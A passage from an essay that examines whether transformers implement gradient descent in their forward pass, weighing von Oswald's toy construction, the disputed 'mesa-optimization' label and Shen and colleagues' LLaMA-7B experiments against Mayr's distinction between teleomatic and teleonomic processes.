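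A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input and answer, which gives 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 and 3 × 2 × 4 = 24. It then multiplies their sum by the learning rate and divides by the number of examples to get 30 × 0.1 / 2 = 1.5. The layer also predicts each example's answer in the same way and subtracts the prediction from the actual answer, leaving 1.5 for the first example and 3 for the second. The next layer repeats the calculation with these remainders in place of the answers and adds 1.125, for a total of 2.625. This matches the result of a second step of gradient descent, which takes w to 0.875. Further layers would bring the answer closer to 6.

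Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small transformers on problems of this kind. Some came to behave very much like gradient descent, and in some cases training arrived at the hand-made weights. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that transformers can also learn more advanced procedures, such as corrections for curvature. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) hypothesizes that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence likewise learns to build a small model of the sequence as it goes along and improve it by gradient steps. This procedure is a by-product of the base optimization, and the paper calls it mesa-optimization, a term from Hubinger and colleagues.

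The blogger nostalgebraist objected to that use of the term, and the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes the objection. The small transformers always reduce squared error, and nobody can make them reduce anything else without changing the circuit. If they count as optimizers, so does any program, since you can always make up an objective that it maximises. In the toy example, changing the loss to absolute error would change the average slope from −5 to −1.5, which the layer has no way of calculating. Squared error isn't written down anywhere in the layer, so by the strict wording of Hubinger's definition this transformer isn't a mesa-optimizer.

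The objection is strong against the label, but it matters less for Mayr's question. The layers store information that moves an estimate toward the best fit, whatever the examples are, and an engineer can copy or alter that information. Mayr doesn't require a program to be easy to redirect, and the table of moves for the corridor was also laborious to redirect.

Whether large language models learn in this way is a separate question. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the transformers in the supporting experiments were trained only on sequences of example problems, whereas language models train on ordinary text. They also note that more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices of the hand-made construction are zero, while the matrices of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B are far denser. This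 second point is weaker, because the same calculation can have hardly any zeros when written in rotated coordinates.

Shen and colleagues' argument from order is better. In the toy example, the layer adds 6 and 24, and it would get the same sum if the examples were in the opposite order. A language model's answers, however, depend noticeably on the order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied much more than they did after training on the examples by gradient descent, including variants that use small batches. This rules out an exact equivalence with gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not gradient-like steps mixed with other processing.

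Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning directly with ordinary training. They put the same examples in the model's prompt or trained the model on them, then compared the ten likeliest next words or word pieces. The two methods agreed less with each other than in-context learning agreed with itself when the order of the examples changed. After training on eight news items, the model sorted 42 per cent of new ones correctly, and it needed 512 items to reach 69 per cent. But the hypothesis is that in-context learning works by gradient descent on some small model inside the network, and the researchers could test only a few guesses about where that model might be. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

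LLaMA-7B is small and old by current standards, so these results may not carry over to later models. *Learning without training* (2025) still calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis, and adds that most tests on standard transformers have used prompts made of input-output pairs, which are a small part of what people give a language model. A forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, asks how a language model would work out from a prompt which loss to reduce. A transformer trained only to fit lines doesn't face that problem, because training has already set the loss.

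The small transformers are a problem for the two-level reading even if no large language model does this, because they are trained networks too. The training script runs gradient descent on the network's weights, and the forward pass runs it on the estimate for the new input. On the two-level reading, the script's descent is teleomatic because each step follows only the local slope. But the steps in the forward pass use the same arithmetic and also follow only the local slope, so by the same reasoning part of what the policy does is teleomatic. If we instead call the forward pass's descent teleonomic because the weights are a program that carries it out, then the script's descent is teleonomic too, because the script is also a program that carries out gradient descent. We could label the two differently only by where they happen, but Mayr's terms depend on what controls a process.

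The descent in the forward pass depends on the trained weights, since a transformer with random weights doesn't fit lines. This distinguishes it from the diffusion of salts in the turtle's nerves, a teleomatic part of a teleonomic whole that happens whether or not there is a program. Nobody designed the descent in the forward pass, but that doesn't make it teleomatic, because a program's origin is irrelevant for Mayr.

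Both processes stop after a fixed number of steps. A two-layer transformer's answer reaches only 2.625, well short of 6, because the model has no more layers, much as a training script stops after its last update.
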